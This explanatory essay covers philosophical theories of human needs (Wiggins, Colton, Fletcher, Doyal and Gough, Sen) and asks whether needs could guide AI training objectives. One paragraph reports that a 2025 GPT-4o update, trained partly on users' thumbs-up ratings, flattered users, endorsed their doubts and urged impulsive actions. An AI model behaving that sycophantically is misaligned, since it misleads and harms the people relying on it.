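# Human needs: what they are, whether they can be measured, and whether they can guide AI design

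## Needs, wants and the goals given to AI systems

A human need is something a person must have for their life to go tolerably well. Food, sleep and shelter are the usual examples, and many accounts add company and some control over one's own life. Philosophers and psychologists distinguish needs from wants because people often want things that do them no good, and sometimes don't want things they cannot do without. The distinction has long mattered in ethics and poverty policy. It now also matters for AI because developers train AI systems largely on what people choose, rate highly or keep using, which is better evidence of what people want than of what they need.

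A four-year-old may push away a plate of rice and lentils and ask for sweets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* uses the eating habits of young children to show that a person can fail to want what they need. A *want* is something a person desires, whether or not having it does them good. A *preference* is a ranking of options, such as sweets over biscuits and biscuits over lentils. A parent can discover the child's ranking by asking, or by setting out all three foods and watching which the child finishes first, but can't learn from either method whether the child has eaten properly.

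A child who wants sweets from a high shelf needs a chair to reach them. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, calls this a *goal need*, a need for something that serves an aim the person happens to have, as a smoker needs a match. If the child loses interest in the sweets, the need for the chair disappears, but the need for food remains. Colton calls the need for food a *welfare need*, a need for something that promotes a certain minimum quality of life, and gives a toothbrush and a friend as other examples. McLeod (2015), in *Two Philosophies of Needs*, defends the view that some needs do not depend on anyone's aims. On that view, a person can leave such a need unmet but cannot get rid of it by deciding to. Other philosophers reply that people need even food only as a means to some further end, such as staying healthy.

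The same thing can fall under several of these headings. Breakfast may be a want, a goal need and a welfare need at once. Fardell (2022), in *Well-Being as Need Satisfaction*, points out that wants and needs are not opposites, and that some things are neither. An improving but dull book, for example, might benefit a person who neither wants nor needs it. For Fardell, welfare needs are distinguished by a kind of objectivity, in that whether a person has one does not depend on what they currently believe or wish. Welfare needs also give other people a reason to help meet them, which goal needs alone do not. An arsonist needs a match to start a fire, but that need gives nobody a reason to provide one.

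Everyday speech also blurs the difference between a need and its *satisfiers*, the particular things or activities that meet it. *Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence* (Watkins and Human, 2022) uses the example "I need coffee", which makes coffee sound like the only thing that will do. Rice and bread both meet the need for food, and a child who refuses lentils has turned down one satisfier but still needs to eat. Satisfiers vary with place and person even when everyone shares the need. Protecting one's health takes different precautions in the Arctic than in a region with malaria, and one person's recreation is music while another's is walking in the mountains.

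Distinguishing needs from their satisfiers helps answer an old suspicion about needs. People once regarded refrigerators, central heating and internet access as luxuries and now call them needs, so perhaps a need is only a want that society has come to expect people to satisfy. The reply that a refrigerator is a new satisfier for an old need, the need for safe food, is fairly convincing. The same reply is less convincing for the television set, another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples. A defender would have to name the older need that television meets, and recreation is so broad that it would cover almost any popular amusement.

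The *threshold* is the level at which a need counts as met, and the *shortfall* is how far a person is below it. If a woman needs 2,000 kilocalories a day for a healthy life and has food that provides 1,500, her shortfall is 500 kilocalories. She may enjoy food beyond the 2,000, but it does not further meet this need.

The figure of 2,000 depends on a judgement about what sort of life the food is meant to support, and philosophers disagree about this. David Miller, a political philosopher, sets the standard at a minimally decent life in the society to which a person belongs. Colton thinks the ordinary idea of need sets a higher standard, a life that is going well and not merely "okay". Part of Colton's evidence is that people who hear that a friend's life is only fair tend to ask what is missing, but don't ask this about a friend who is doing well. Colton grants that intuitions may differ.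 The higher standard counts many more people as being in need.

Philosophers also distinguish standing, or "dispositional", needs from present, or "occurrent", ones. All people have a standing need for sleep, including someone who woke an hour ago after a full night's rest. Someone who has been awake for twenty-four hours has a present need for sleep, and only a present need gives anyone else a reason to offer a bed. Being *in need* of something implies going without it, but a present need does not always involve a lack. McLeod, for example, remarks on needing a comfortable place to write while sitting in one.

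Theorists' lists of *basic needs*, meaning welfare needs that all people share, are lists of standing needs. For example, self-determination theory, a psychological theory, lists three: autonomy, competence and relatedness. Such lists cannot establish what a particular person lacks at a given time.

### Needs and the rest of a good life

A theory of needs is easy to confuse with a theory of well-being, or what is ultimately good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories of well-being into the three standard types. Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied. Objective list theorists hold that well-being includes goods, such as knowledge or friendship, that do not consist merely in pleasure or satisfied desire.

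Most theories of need describe only a minimum, and a person who has reached it may still lack much that would make life better. These theories can also stay neutral among the three accounts of well-being. A hedonist will object to a child's hunger because it hurts, a desire theorist because it frustrates much else the child wants, and a list theorist because it damages the child's health, but all three can agree that the child needs food. Fardell's theory goes beyond a minimum because it includes needs created by a person's deepest commitments, such as those to a vocation or a relationship. These needs are particular to that person, and meeting them is a major part of how well the person's life goes.

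Desire theories are influential today in large part because economists could observe people's choices but could not easily measure pleasure and pain or compare them between people. By treating well-being as the satisfaction of preferences, and inferring preferences from choices, economists could rank options and put a money value on them. Developers of AI systems have faced much the same measurement problem and have often relied on people's choices as well.

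### How AI systems get their objectives

An *objective* is what developers train or instruct an AI system to achieve, including the score they use in training. For chatbots the central technique has been reinforcement learning from human feedback. It starts from a language model that has already learned, from a very large body of text, to predict which words come next. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides what follows into four steps:

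1. Paid workers, called annotators, rank several of the model's answers to the same request by some criterion, such as which is more helpful.
2. Where several annotators have ranked the same answers, the developer combines their verdicts, for example by majority.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns from these rankings to give any possible answer a score.
4. Further training adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

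The third step makes the method practical. No company could pay people to judge every answer a model produces in training, so the reward model scores the answers instead.

Annotators may pick the better of two answers or give each a mark, say from 1 to 7. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes a drawback of marks, that different people use the scale differently. Developers usually add a penalty to stop the language model from drifting too far from its earlier version in pursuit of a high score. They also repeat the process, collecting new comparisons as the model changes.

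Human ratings are no longer the only source of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two others, automatic checks and rubrics. Automatic checks suit mathematics and programming, where a computer can test the answer. Rubrics break quality down into separate criteria for another AI model to grade. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preferences and rubrics as the two main signals where no automatic check exists. Companies combine these methods with written principles. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in July 2026 that it trained Claude Opus 5 towards the values in a document it calls a constitution, and that it also engages crowd workers for "preference selection".

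The mix of reward signals used in training affects how a model behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules, and whether users like them. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI believed that the thumbs signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. In a small trial before release, users had appeared to like the updated model. The trial probably did measure what users liked, but people can like flattering answers, and it had no separate test of whether the answers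 did them any good.

The annotators who rank answers are usually not the people who will rely on those answers. Coyne distinguishes three things an annotator's verdict could be meant to represent: the designers' own judgement extended to new cases, evidence about some fact or about the community's views, or a decision the annotator has the authority to make on behalf of the public. On the second reading, a ranking could count as evidence about needs if the developer chose annotators who were in a position to know and asked them about needs. Asking annotators to pick the answer they prefer meets neither condition.

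Recommender systems, which decide what appears in a social media feed or a list of suggested videos, mostly learn from what users do rather than from annotators. YouTube at first relied heavily on how often people clicked on a video. *Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that around 2011 and 2012 it made watch time and the length of a visit its main targets. One explanation is that relying on clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, while watch time was a better sign that viewers found a video worthwhile. The trade publication PPC Land reported that the social network X published the code for its feed on 20 January 2026. According to PPC Land, that version estimated the probability of 15 different user actions for each post and combined them into a weighted score. The actions included likes, replies and time spent on the post, as well as signs of displeasure such as blocking the author.

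Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that signals of this kind favour quick, emotional reactions over considered judgement, because quick reactions are more frequent and easier to predict. A system can then become very good at predicting behaviour without getting any closer to what its users value on reflection. Lerman proposes this explanation without a new experiment to support it, but the YouTube case fits the claim about quick reactions, because a click records little more than a moment's curiosity.

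### Why an objective has to be measurable

Researchers can measure a child's weight with a scale, but they have to infer how lonely someone is from indicators, such as answers to a questionnaire. A property like loneliness, which nobody can observe directly, is called a *construct*. To measure loneliness, a researcher might ask people how often they feel left out, or whether they have someone to talk to. The inference can be wrong if people are too embarrassed to answer truthfully, or if the questions measure shyness instead.

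Training on human ratings already depends on a construct. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the reward statistically, as a hidden quantity that developers infer from noisy human comparisons. Developers observe only that an annotator chose one answer over another on one occasion, and they use a reward model to estimate how good people consider each answer.

A training objective has to produce a number because training repeatedly scores a model's answers and changes the model so that higher-scoring answers become more probable. Developers cannot train a model to "help this person meet their need for company" until somebody decides what counts as doing it better or worse and finds a way to score each answer accordingly. They can put the aim into a written instruction, but if they want to train a model to follow it, a person or another model must still judge which answers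 comply.

Training an AI system to meet a need optimizes a score meant to measure that need, so it serves the need only as far as the score tracks it. The gap between score and need may be small for food, since nutrition has physical measures and a fairly well understood threshold. It could be much wider for closeness to other people, where the evidence is mostly self-reported. Watkins and Human, who call for AI that serves needs, accordingly ask for needs that are "well-defined and measurable".

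Whether needs could guide AI systems better than wants depends on three questions. The first is whether anyone can define needs separately from wants, without just relabelling what a society has come to expect. If so, the second is whether researchers can measure them, including psychological needs, which no instrument measures directly. The third is whether developers could then build a system that serves a person's needs when that person may be asking for something else.

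## What it means to need something

Brian Barry, a political philosopher, argued in 1965 that nobody deciding what to do has to take special account of need. On his view, to say that someone needs a thing is only to say that the thing is a means to some end. A smoker who says "I need a match" has told the listener what the smoker wants to do and what it takes to do it. If every claim of need were like that, a need would be no more than a want together with a fact about how to satisfy it. Barry's argument has four steps:

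1. Whenever someone says "A needs X", it makes sense to ask what A needs X for.
2. "A needs X" is therefore short for "A needs X in order to Y", and the claim is incomplete until the speaker supplies Y.
3. X matters only as a means to Y, so any reason to provide X comes from the value of Y.
4. The claim of need therefore adds no reason of its own, and anyone deciding whether to provide X should ask about Y.

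The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example "Mary needs a hat" illustrates the argument well. Mary might want the hat to avoid sunburn or to look smart at a wedding, and a friend deciding whether to lend her one learns more from the purpose than from the word "needs". Barry accepted that when people speak of human needs, the unstated end is usually one of a few, such as health, but he thought the need was "still derivative".

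Reader recounts in *A Philosophy of Need* that the philosopher David Wiggins came to the subject of need partly through plans for new ring roads in London. Planners had weighed the destruction of people's homes and communities against a vast number of small time savings for drivers, and the time savings outweighed everything else. Wiggins thought this calculation ignored something of obvious moral importance, and he looked for arguments that sceptics about need would have to answer.

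### Whether every need depends on a purpose

Step 1 is open to some dispute. If someone says that a baby needs a clean nappy, it would be bizarre to ask what for. But a parent could still answer, so the question may seem bizarre only because the answer is obvious.

McLeod accepts the question but denies that the answer must name anybody's purpose. A plant needs water to survive, and would need it in a world without gardeners or any other minds. The claim that all needs depend on ends is therefore hard to believe if an end is something that a mind intends, because it implies that plants in such a world have no needs. If "end" also covers outcomes that nobody intends, such as survival, then some needs exist whatever anyone wants, and Barry's opponents can accept the claim. Likewise, a newborn needs milk before it can form any aims, and needs it just as much if it has been abandoned and nobody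 intends to feed it.

This reply challenges the idea that a need is a kind of want, but it does not challenge step 3. A weed needs water as much as a rose does, yet the gardener has a reason to water only the rose, because of the value of the rose's survival. Barry could replace "purpose" with "outcome" throughout and keep his conclusion.

Wiggins replies that the word "need" has two senses. In one, the speaker has to supply the purpose, which can be almost anything. In the other, which he calls categorical or absolute, the purpose of avoiding harm is part of the word's meaning. Saying in this sense that a woman needs insulin means that she will come to harm without it, and a listener who asks "What for?" has not understood. A true claim of categorical need therefore provides a reason to help that doesn't depend on any further purpose.

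In *Needing and Necessity*, Fletcher (2018) doubts that "need" has two senses. "Needs" works like "must", and linguists no longer think that "must" changes its meaning between "John must tell the truth" and "What goes up must come down". In both sentences it means that something holds in every possibility that meets a certain standard, and the context shows whether the standard is morality or the laws of nature. Similarly, "Hillary needs 2,383 delegates to win the nomination" means that she has 2,383 delegates in every possibility in which she wins under the rules. "Hillary needs water" could mean that she is dehydrated, but because the word "needs" doesn't itself refer to harm, it could also mean that a dystopian government requires citizens to carry water, or that somebody should water her prize plants.

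*The Necessity of 'Need'* (Shaw, 2023) recovers part of Wiggins's view from grammar. An evil king who orders Tom's execution can truly say "Tom needs to be executed", but it would be false to say that Tom *has a need* to be executed. Similarly, an engineer can say that a noise needs to stay below 80 decibels, but the noise doesn't have a need for anything. Shaw concludes that "has a need" requires a standard centred on the subject of the sentence, and that listeners usually take this to be the subject's welfare unless the context suggests otherwise. "Need" might therefore have a single meaning and still, in some constructions, suggest harm without mentioning it. The evidence is judgements about which sentences sound right, and it explains why claims of need sound weighty. Whether they deserve that weight depends partly on what it is to need something in order to avoid harm.

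### Wiggins's analysis and its counterexamples

Wiggins answers in terms of possible futures. In Colton's reconstruction, a person works out whether they now need X as follows:

1. Hold the past and the laws of nature as they actually are.
2. Consider every future that could realistically follow. Leave out those that are economically or technologically out of reach, and those that involve unacceptable acts.
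3. Keep only the futures in which the person is unharmed at some chosen later time. There must be at least one.
4. If the person has X in all of these, they need X now.

Someone with worn-out shoes needs money even though they could steal a new pair, because futures that involve unacceptable acts don't count.

Colton tests the analysis on a traveller who wakes up stranded in the desert at sunset, wearing shorts and a T-shirt, with dangerous cold on the way. A large fire, warm clothes or a dune buggy would each save the traveller, who would say "Yes, I need that" if asked about any one of them. But the unharmed futures include some with only a fire, some with only clothes and some with only a buggy. Since none of the three appears in every unharmed future, Wiggins's analysis implies that the traveller needs none of them, and needs only "something that will keep me warm or take me to safety".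 A defender could accept this and call the fire and the clothes satisfiers of that general need, but then a great many everyday claims, such as "I need a coat", would be false.

One way out is to deny that needing something always involves necessity. *Needs of the mind* (Queloz, 2026) argues this about people's needs for concepts, such as the concept of sexism. A concept can be what a situation calls for, as a key fits a lock, even if people could have managed without it. Applied to the desert example, this view would allow that the traveller needs the fire and also needs the clothes. But it would also make it easier to pass off something merely useful as a need.

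Wiggins's analysis also implies that we need some things that make no difference to anyone. For example, in every possible future, each animal born a thousand years from now is identical to itself. This is therefore true in every future in which I am unharmed, so on his analysis I need it to be true. Fletcher's account has a similar consequence. He accepts that "Hillary needs 2+2=4" is true, though strange to say. Colton takes this result as a sign that something is missing from such accounts, because a person should be better off in some way when a need is met than when it isn't.

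The painful dental appointment is a more serious problem for Wiggins's analysis. Suppose someone has preventive treatment booked for tomorrow with a competent dentist. They will be unharmed tomorrow only if they skip the appointment. The analysis requires only one time at which this is true, so it implies that they need to skip it.

On Wiggins's analysis, a person needs to do something only if they do it in every realistic future in which they are unharmed. Suppose random atomic decay has a 70% chance of setting off a bomb. Anyone nearby needs to get away from it. But in some realistic futures a person walks up to the bomb and it doesn't go off, so the analysis implies that nobody needs to get away. The same problem arises for vaccines and seat belts when the danger really is a matter of chance.

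### Colton's analysis

Colton stops asking what all the unharmed futures have in common, and asks what would happen if the person went without. Let P be a statement about the present or future, such as "I have warm clothes tonight". A person now needs P to be true if and only if, were P false, both of these would hold:

- (i) for some stretch of time, their life would be unsatisfactory and, on average, worse than it would be with P true;
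- (ii) the rest of their life would be worse in total than it would be with P true.

"Unsatisfactory" means below the threshold, wherever that lies. The desert traveller now needs the clothes, because without them, as things stand, the night would be terrible. The same is true of the fire and the buggy, though the traveller would not need this particular buggy if another stood nearby. A drug that eases severe pain without removing it also counts as something the patient needs, because clause (i) does not require P to bring anyone up to the threshold.

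What a person needs therefore depends on what else is available. Passengers in a falling plane may need to put on parachutes and jump, but if there are no parachutes on board, it doesn't follow that they need to jump.

The dentist example shows why there are two clauses. Colton gives no figures, so the following are made up. Suppose each day of life has a value, the threshold is 5, and the treatment affects the next 100 days.

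| | Tomorrow | Each of the next 100 days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going to the dentist | 3 | 7 | 703 |
| Skipping the appointment | 6 | 6 | 606 |

This person doesn't need to skip the appointment. If they go, tomorrow falls to 3, which is below 5 and worse than 6, so clause (i) holds. But the total is then 703 instead of 606, so their life is not worse overall and clause (ii) fails.

More surprisingly, they don't need to go either. If they stay at home, every day has a value of 6, which is above the threshold, so clause (i) isn't met. On these figures, the treatment adds 97 points but isn't a need. If skipping it instead lowered each of the 100 days to 4, the total would be 406, all 100 of those days would be below the threshold, and the person would need to go.

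Colton rejected two simpler versions. In the first, a person needs P only if the rest of their life, taken as a whole, would be unsatisfactory without it. Under this version, someone with a good life ahead would not need a painkiller for an hour's headache. The second counts only the time spent below the threshold. Under this version, an airline passenger who accepts a generous payment to take a later flight would have needed to refuse it, because refusing would have spared her a tedious afternoon at the airport. Clause (ii) avoids this result by counting the money, even though the money is a luxury.

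That solution is less attractive where the sacrifice is worse than boredom. Suppose a contestant goes without food for a week to win a large prize. If the prize improves her life enough to make up for the week, clause (ii) fails and she doesn't count as needing food that week. Most people would probably say that she does need it and is going without for the sake of the money.

### Needs under risk

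To account for dangers that may never materialise, Colton replaces the value of a person's life with its expected value, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. A person now needs P if and only if it is now very likely that, when the time for P arrives, P would make the expected value of some stretch of their life less unsatisfactory and raise the expected total. The "very likely" condition allows needs for future things to come and go. Someone doesn't need to attend a friend's wedding while the marriage is improbable, but does once the date is near.

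Suppose the person in the bomb example has a life at 7, and the threshold is 5. Colton scores the time after death as 0 for simplicity. Staying away keeps the value at 7. Going near gives a 30% chance of 7 and a 70% chance of 0, or an expected value of 2.1. That is well below the threshold, so the person needs to stay away.

This version has trouble with small risks. If cycling without a helmet carried a 1% risk of death, riding without one would lower the expected value of a cyclist's life from 7 to 6.93, which is still above the threshold of 5, so the cyclist would not need the helmet. A cyclist whose life stood at exactly 5 would need it, because the expected value would drop to 4.95. It seems wrong that people need safety equipment only if their lives are not going very well, and Colton meant the analysis to cover helmets. It might be better to define needs by whether P lowers the *chance*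 of falling below the threshold. That would treat both cyclists alike, though it would require a rule about how small a reduction counts.

Ignorance causes a different problem. Suppose you drink one of two cups of water and then learn that one of them was poisoned. You would say you need an antidote. But if you drank the clean cup, you are in no danger and so have no welfare need for the antidote. Colton replies that you have a goal need, because you aim to improve your prospects as far as you can tell. This preserves the definition but fits awkwardly with the idea that only welfare needs give other people a reason to help. A doctor who knew no more than you would surely have a reason to give you the antidote.

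### Addiction and strong desire

Harry Frankfurt, in a 1984 paper, sorted needs by their relation to desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his three classes:

- *Free volitional needs* serve a desire that the person could choose not to have.
- *Constrained volitional needs* serve a desire that the person cannot get rid of, such as an addiction.
- *Non-volitional needs* do not depend on desire at all, like a sick person's need for medicine.

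Frankfurt held that people are harmed by going without what they need only when the need doesn't depend on their desires (a non-volitional need) or comes from a desire they can't control (a constrained need). He thought only these needs have special moral force.

A heroin addict in withdrawal cannot simply decide to stop wanting the drug and will go on suffering without it. Frankfurt's classes explain why this seems different from a passing wish, but they also give the addict's need for heroin moral force, as they do the need for medicine. Frankfurt has separated desires that people can give up from desires that they cannot, rather than needs from desires.

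On Colton's definition, whether the addict needs heroin depends on what would happen after the withdrawal period. Suppose that if the addict is refused the drug, they have ten days at 1 and then recover to 100 days at 6, for a total of 610. If they are given the drug, they have ten days at 4 and then 100 days at 3, for a total of 340. Clause (i) holds because withdrawal is dreadful, but clause (ii) fails, so the addict does not need the heroin. Now suppose that refusal would bring no recovery, so the 100 days are at 3 either way. The total after refusal is then 310, which is less than 340, so the addict does need the heroin. This seems to me a better account than Frankfurt's because it includes the addict's future as well as the strength of the craving.

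Ordinary English allows both verdicts on whether Tom needs heroin. In Shaw's version of the case, a doctor would deny that Tom needs to take heroin but could agree that Tom *has a need* to take it. "Needs" here refers to medical advice, while "has a need" refers to something in Tom, in this case his craving. Shaw also imagines a Tom who dislikes his nose and is considering risky cosmetic surgery. Saying that he has a need for the operation sounds false, but it begins to sound more appropriate if he has been obsessed with his nose for years. Whether such sentences sound right usually depends more on a person's welfare than on their desires, unless a desire is strong enough to take priority.

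English uses "need" for both an objective requirement and a felt lack, and the two ideas have long been mixed. Queloz traces the idea of a felt lack to Denis Diderot, who in the eighteenth century defined a need as an unpleasant feeling caused by the absence of something one desires. German still has separate words for the two ideas, *Bedarf* for the requirement and *Bedürfnis* for the felt lack.

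Philosophers have been fairly successful at separating need from desire in cases where a person has one without the other. An unconscious person with severe dehydration needs water but wants nothing. McLeod (2011), in *Knowledge of Need*, argues that people do not learn of even their own needs simply by feeling them, but have to infer them from signs and symptoms, as they do with illnesses.

The separation between needs and desires is much weaker when frustrating a desire itself makes life go badly. If missing a concert would leave a fan miserable for a week, and nothing later would make up for it, then the fan needs to go, on Colton's definition. Wiggins has a stricter category, *vital needs*. A need is vital if going without would be gravely bad, the need is entrenched (it resists change), and hardly anything else would do instead. This would exclude the fan, who will get over missing the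 concert and might be satisfied by another one. The addict's need for heroin could meet all three conditions, at least where no substitute drug is available.

How far needs differ from wants also depends on what makes a life go well, which Colton deliberately leaves open. On a desire theory, an unsatisfied desire lowers well-being directly, so the fan's disappointment matters even without the misery. A desire theorist who adopts Colton's definition would therefore define needs in terms of desires, even when someone needs a particular thing they never wanted.

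### Whether need has moral force of its own

If needing something means requiring it to avoid harm, perhaps we could make moral arguments in terms of harm, without mentioning need. Fletcher raises this objection to what he calls *ambitious* needs theory, the view of Soran Reader and Gillian Brock that need is fundamental to moral thinking and cannot be reduced to other concepts. He does not object to the *moderate* view that some needs matter more than others.

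Fletcher asks which standard stands behind the needs that are supposed to be special. If it is morality, then "Hillary needs water" means that morality requires that she have water. Her need then cannot justify the moral requirement, because it *is* the requirement. This reading would also imply that the unconscious, dehydrated person doesn't need water if nobody is near enough to help, because nobody would then have a duty to provide it.

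The more plausible standard is the person's own good. On this standard, "Hillary needs water" means that she has water in every possibility in which she avoids harm. Her need then matters only because she would be harmed without water, and anyone could say that without the word "need". Fletcher concludes that the concept of need adds nothing to moral thought beyond what harm and well-being already provide.

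Barry reached a similar conclusion by a different argument, and Wiggins's reply to Barry does not answer Fletcher. If avoiding harm is part of what "need" means, we have even more reason to think that a statement about harm could replace a statement about need. I think Fletcher is right, but the word is still useful, because "she needs insulin" is a quick way to say that she will be badly off without it and that getting it matters more than most things she would like.

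Colton is cautious about how much more needs matter than luxuries. A person may need a wife, a miracle or good weather without having a right to any of them, and one person's need does not always come before another's luxury. If a god could turn someone's good year into a blissful one by prolonging a stranger's migraine by five minutes, perhaps the god should do it. Colton suggests that need matters partly because raising a life towards "good" seems important in a way that raising it beyond "good" does not. Why that would be so is a question about the value of lives, which people could ask without using the concept of need.

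### Where the threshold lies

With a threshold of 5, the dentist's patient did not need to go. If the threshold is raised to 6.5 and everything else stays the same, the 100 days at 6 that follow from skipping the appointment become unsatisfactory, so the patient does need to go. Under this definition, whether someone needs something depends on a threshold and a set of values, but the definition doesn't provide either.

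Proposals for the threshold vary widely. Elizabeth Anscombe tied a living thing's needs to what it must have to flourish. Pölzler (2021), in *Basic needs in normative contexts*, finds that most writers on basic needs set the standard much lower, at avoiding serious harm, which includes more than death. Garrett Thomson's version excludes any impairment that would clear up by itself. That may suit a theory of what governments owe people, but it implies that someone with a bad headache doesn't need a painkiller.

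Fletcher gives a counterexample to any fixed, low threshold. Felipe is flourishing when he catches an illness that will not kill him or destroy his capacity to act. Without a transplant, he will have long periods of moderate pain, much less enjoyment, and less ability to pursue his projects. It seems plainly true that he needs a transplant, although he is in no danger of falling to a minimal level. Colton's higher threshold, a life that is going well, gives the right answer only if the illness takes Felipe below it.

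Fletcher thinks it more plausible to set the threshold at each person's current condition, so that people need whatever prevents them from becoming worse off. This works for Felipe and the headache, but it works badly for someone who has been underfed for years and will stay just as underfed without help. More food would make that person better off, but going without it would not make them worse off than they are now, so by this measure they don't need it. Frankfurt saw this problem and held that a stable bad condition still does harm, because the time spent in it adds up. Colton objects that this better explains why a person needs a cure than why they need something that would only improve the condition a little.

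Popular usage doesn't settle the matter either. *Broad, subjective, relative*, a 2023 study of how lay people understand basic needs, found its participants divided over whether such needs have to do with avoiding harm. They linked basic needs more strongly with flourishing than with serious harm. They also strongly denied that basic needs must be objective or the same for everyone, contrary to nearly all the philosophers. Some participants may have been thinking of satisfiers, such as sushi, rather than needs, such as food. That could explain their answers about universality, but it is less obvious how it would explain the stronger link with flourishing.

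None of these accounts of need includes its own standard of a good enough life. Wiggins relies on the idea of harm but never defines it precisely. Colton says what an unmet need does to a person, but takes the threshold and the source of well-being from elsewhere. Fletcher replaces the fixed threshold with the person's present level, and so has to explain why that level is the right comparison for people who have never had enough. Anyone who wants to say which needs all people share has to defend such a standard first.

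## Basic needs in philosophy and social policy, and how they are measured

In *Meeting Needs* (1987), the philosopher David Braybrooke based his standard of a good enough life on what most adults do. He counted something as a basic need if a person without it could not carry out four social roles: citizen, parent, householder and worker. Someone who has never been to school may be unable to follow an election or hold most jobs, so education is a basic need. Braybrooke asked what people need to have a real choice of filling these roles, whether or not they fill them, so a childless woman has the same basic needs as a mother.

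Braybrooke's list, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes food, water, exercise, rest, companionship, education, social acceptance, sexual activity, recreation and freedom from harassment. Some of these, such as sexual activity, do not obviously follow from the four roles. Celibate priests vote, work and keep house, and could have become parents if they had chosen to. Sexual activity may be on the list because Braybrooke compiled it partly by looking for common elements in other people's lists. The roles also fit some people badly. For example, a ninety-year-old dying of cancer needs morphine, but not in order to work or raise children.

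Len Doyal and Ian Gough, in *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), looked for what people require in any society at all. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Whatever people want to achieve, they have to take part in some form of social life to achieve it.
2. Nobody can do so without serious impairment unless they are physically healthy and have the mental capacity to deliberate and choose, which Doyal and Gough call autonomy.
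3. Health and autonomy are therefore basic needs for everyone, whatever they want.
4. Anything that people everywhere must have to avoid lasting damage to their health or autonomy is an *intermediate need*.

Autonomy in this sense is a capacity, whereas in self-determination theory the word means the experience of acting willingly. Doyal and Gough's intermediate needs include nutritious food and clean water, protective housing, safe work and surroundings, health care, security in childhood, close relationships, physical and economic security, education, and safe contraception and childbirth.

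The fourth step means that evidence could change much of the list. For example, if studies found that adults whose parents neglected them were as healthy and as able to plan and decide as other adults, security in childhood would have to come off the list. The phrase "without serious impairment" is more of a problem. Deaf people participate fully in a community that signs but less in one that does not, so how much a physical condition impairs someone depends partly on their society.

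David Miller makes that dependence on society part of his definition of a need. He defines needs as what people require for a minimally decent life in their own society, so some needs are universal and others are local. Food is a basic need because a decent life requires it everywhere, while literacy is a *societal need* because a decent life requires it only in some societies, including all technologically advanced ones. He holds that societal needs are still matters of fact. A Swede who cannot read will struggle to find work or deal with officials, whatever anyone thinks about it.

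Some local standards are less worth meeting than others. Suppose custom requires a funeral feast that costs a poor family a year's income. A family that cannot pay may lose its standing, so by Miller's definition it needs the money. A government could pay for the feasts, but poor families would probably gain more from a change in the custom.

The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef listed nine needs: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, leisure, creation, identity and freedom. He held that these are the same in every culture and period, and that only their satisfiers change. One satisfier can serve several needs at once, as breastfeeding gives a baby food, protection and affection. Others only seem to serve a need, as a status symbol may seem to give its owner an identity. Max-Neef's account of satisfiers is more detailed than Doyal and Gough's, but his test for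 a need is weaker, because it is hard to say what evidence would justify removing leisure from his list or adding a tenth need.

### Whether needs change with society

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection that no single list of needs could cover everyone. A Bedouin might claim to need camels, swords and good copies of the Koran, while a young New Yorker might claim to need fast internet and reliable trains. The reply is again that they have the same needs but different satisfiers. Braybrooke also addressed differences within one society by separating "course-of-life" needs, which nearly everyone there has, from "adventitious" needs, which are goal needs that come with a particular project, such as a violinist's need for new strings.

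Internet access is a harder case. In 1990, a man could apply for unemployment benefit by filling in a paper form at an office. If the office has since closed and the form exists only online, he now needs the internet for his economic security, which is on Doyal and Gough's list. His need for an income has not changed, but only one satisfier remains. Rao and Min (2017), in *Decent Living Standards*, make a similar argument about information. People could once rely on newspapers, but new technologies can make older ones obsolete. Even where newspapers survive, people who rely on them alone get much less information and take part in society on worse terms.

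Doyal and Gough would therefore call internet access a new satisfier, while Miller could call it a new societal need, like literacy. On either description the man is badly off without a connection, but calling the internet a satisfier leaves open whether something else could meet his need. A government could give him a connection or reopen the office, and reopening the office may be better if he has never used a computer. That option is easier to miss if internet access is treated as the need itself.

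As with television and recreation, the reply works less well when the older need is very broad. If the need is "participation", expensive trainers are a satisfier for any teenager whose classmates mock cheap ones. To tell a satisfier from a merely popular purchase, we have to look at what happens to people who lack it and cannot get a substitute. The man without internet loses his income, while someone without a film subscription loses some entertainment and can find other kinds. The distinction between needs and satisfiers cannot show that a particular request comes from a need, so each theory still relies on its own test of harm or impairment to show that.

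### Needs and capabilities

In the 1970s, aid agencies and development economists adopted the Basic Needs Approach. Economic growth was doing too little for the poorest people in low-income countries, so they proposed to aim directly at needs such as food, water, health and schooling. By the end of the 1980s, the *capability approach*, developed by the economist Amartya Sen, had largely replaced the Basic Needs Approach. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum later added a list of central capabilities. The capability approach also shaped the United Nations' Human Development Index, first published in 1990.

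Sen calls what a person does or is, such as being well nourished, a *functioning*. A *capability* is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. In his example, someone who fasts may eat as little as someone who is starving, but only the person who fasts could have eaten. Sen thinks this option matters to how well off people are, and that a policy aimed only at functionings might justify forcing people to eat healthily.

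In *Conceptualising Capabilities and Dimensions of Advantage as Needs*, Fardell (2020) answers the objections to needs that helped Sen's approach to prevail. Sen argued that needs cover only means, mostly commodities, and only enough of them for a minimal life. Fardell grants that this describes most of the Basic Needs Approach in practice, but two of its leading theorists, Frances Stewart and Paul Streeten, wanted people to have a "full life", which included non-material goods. Fardell argues that something can be necessary either as a means to an end or as a part of it. A ladder is necessary for reaching a roof, while a friendship may be necessary to a good life as a part of it. If so, people can need some of the ends of life as well as the means.

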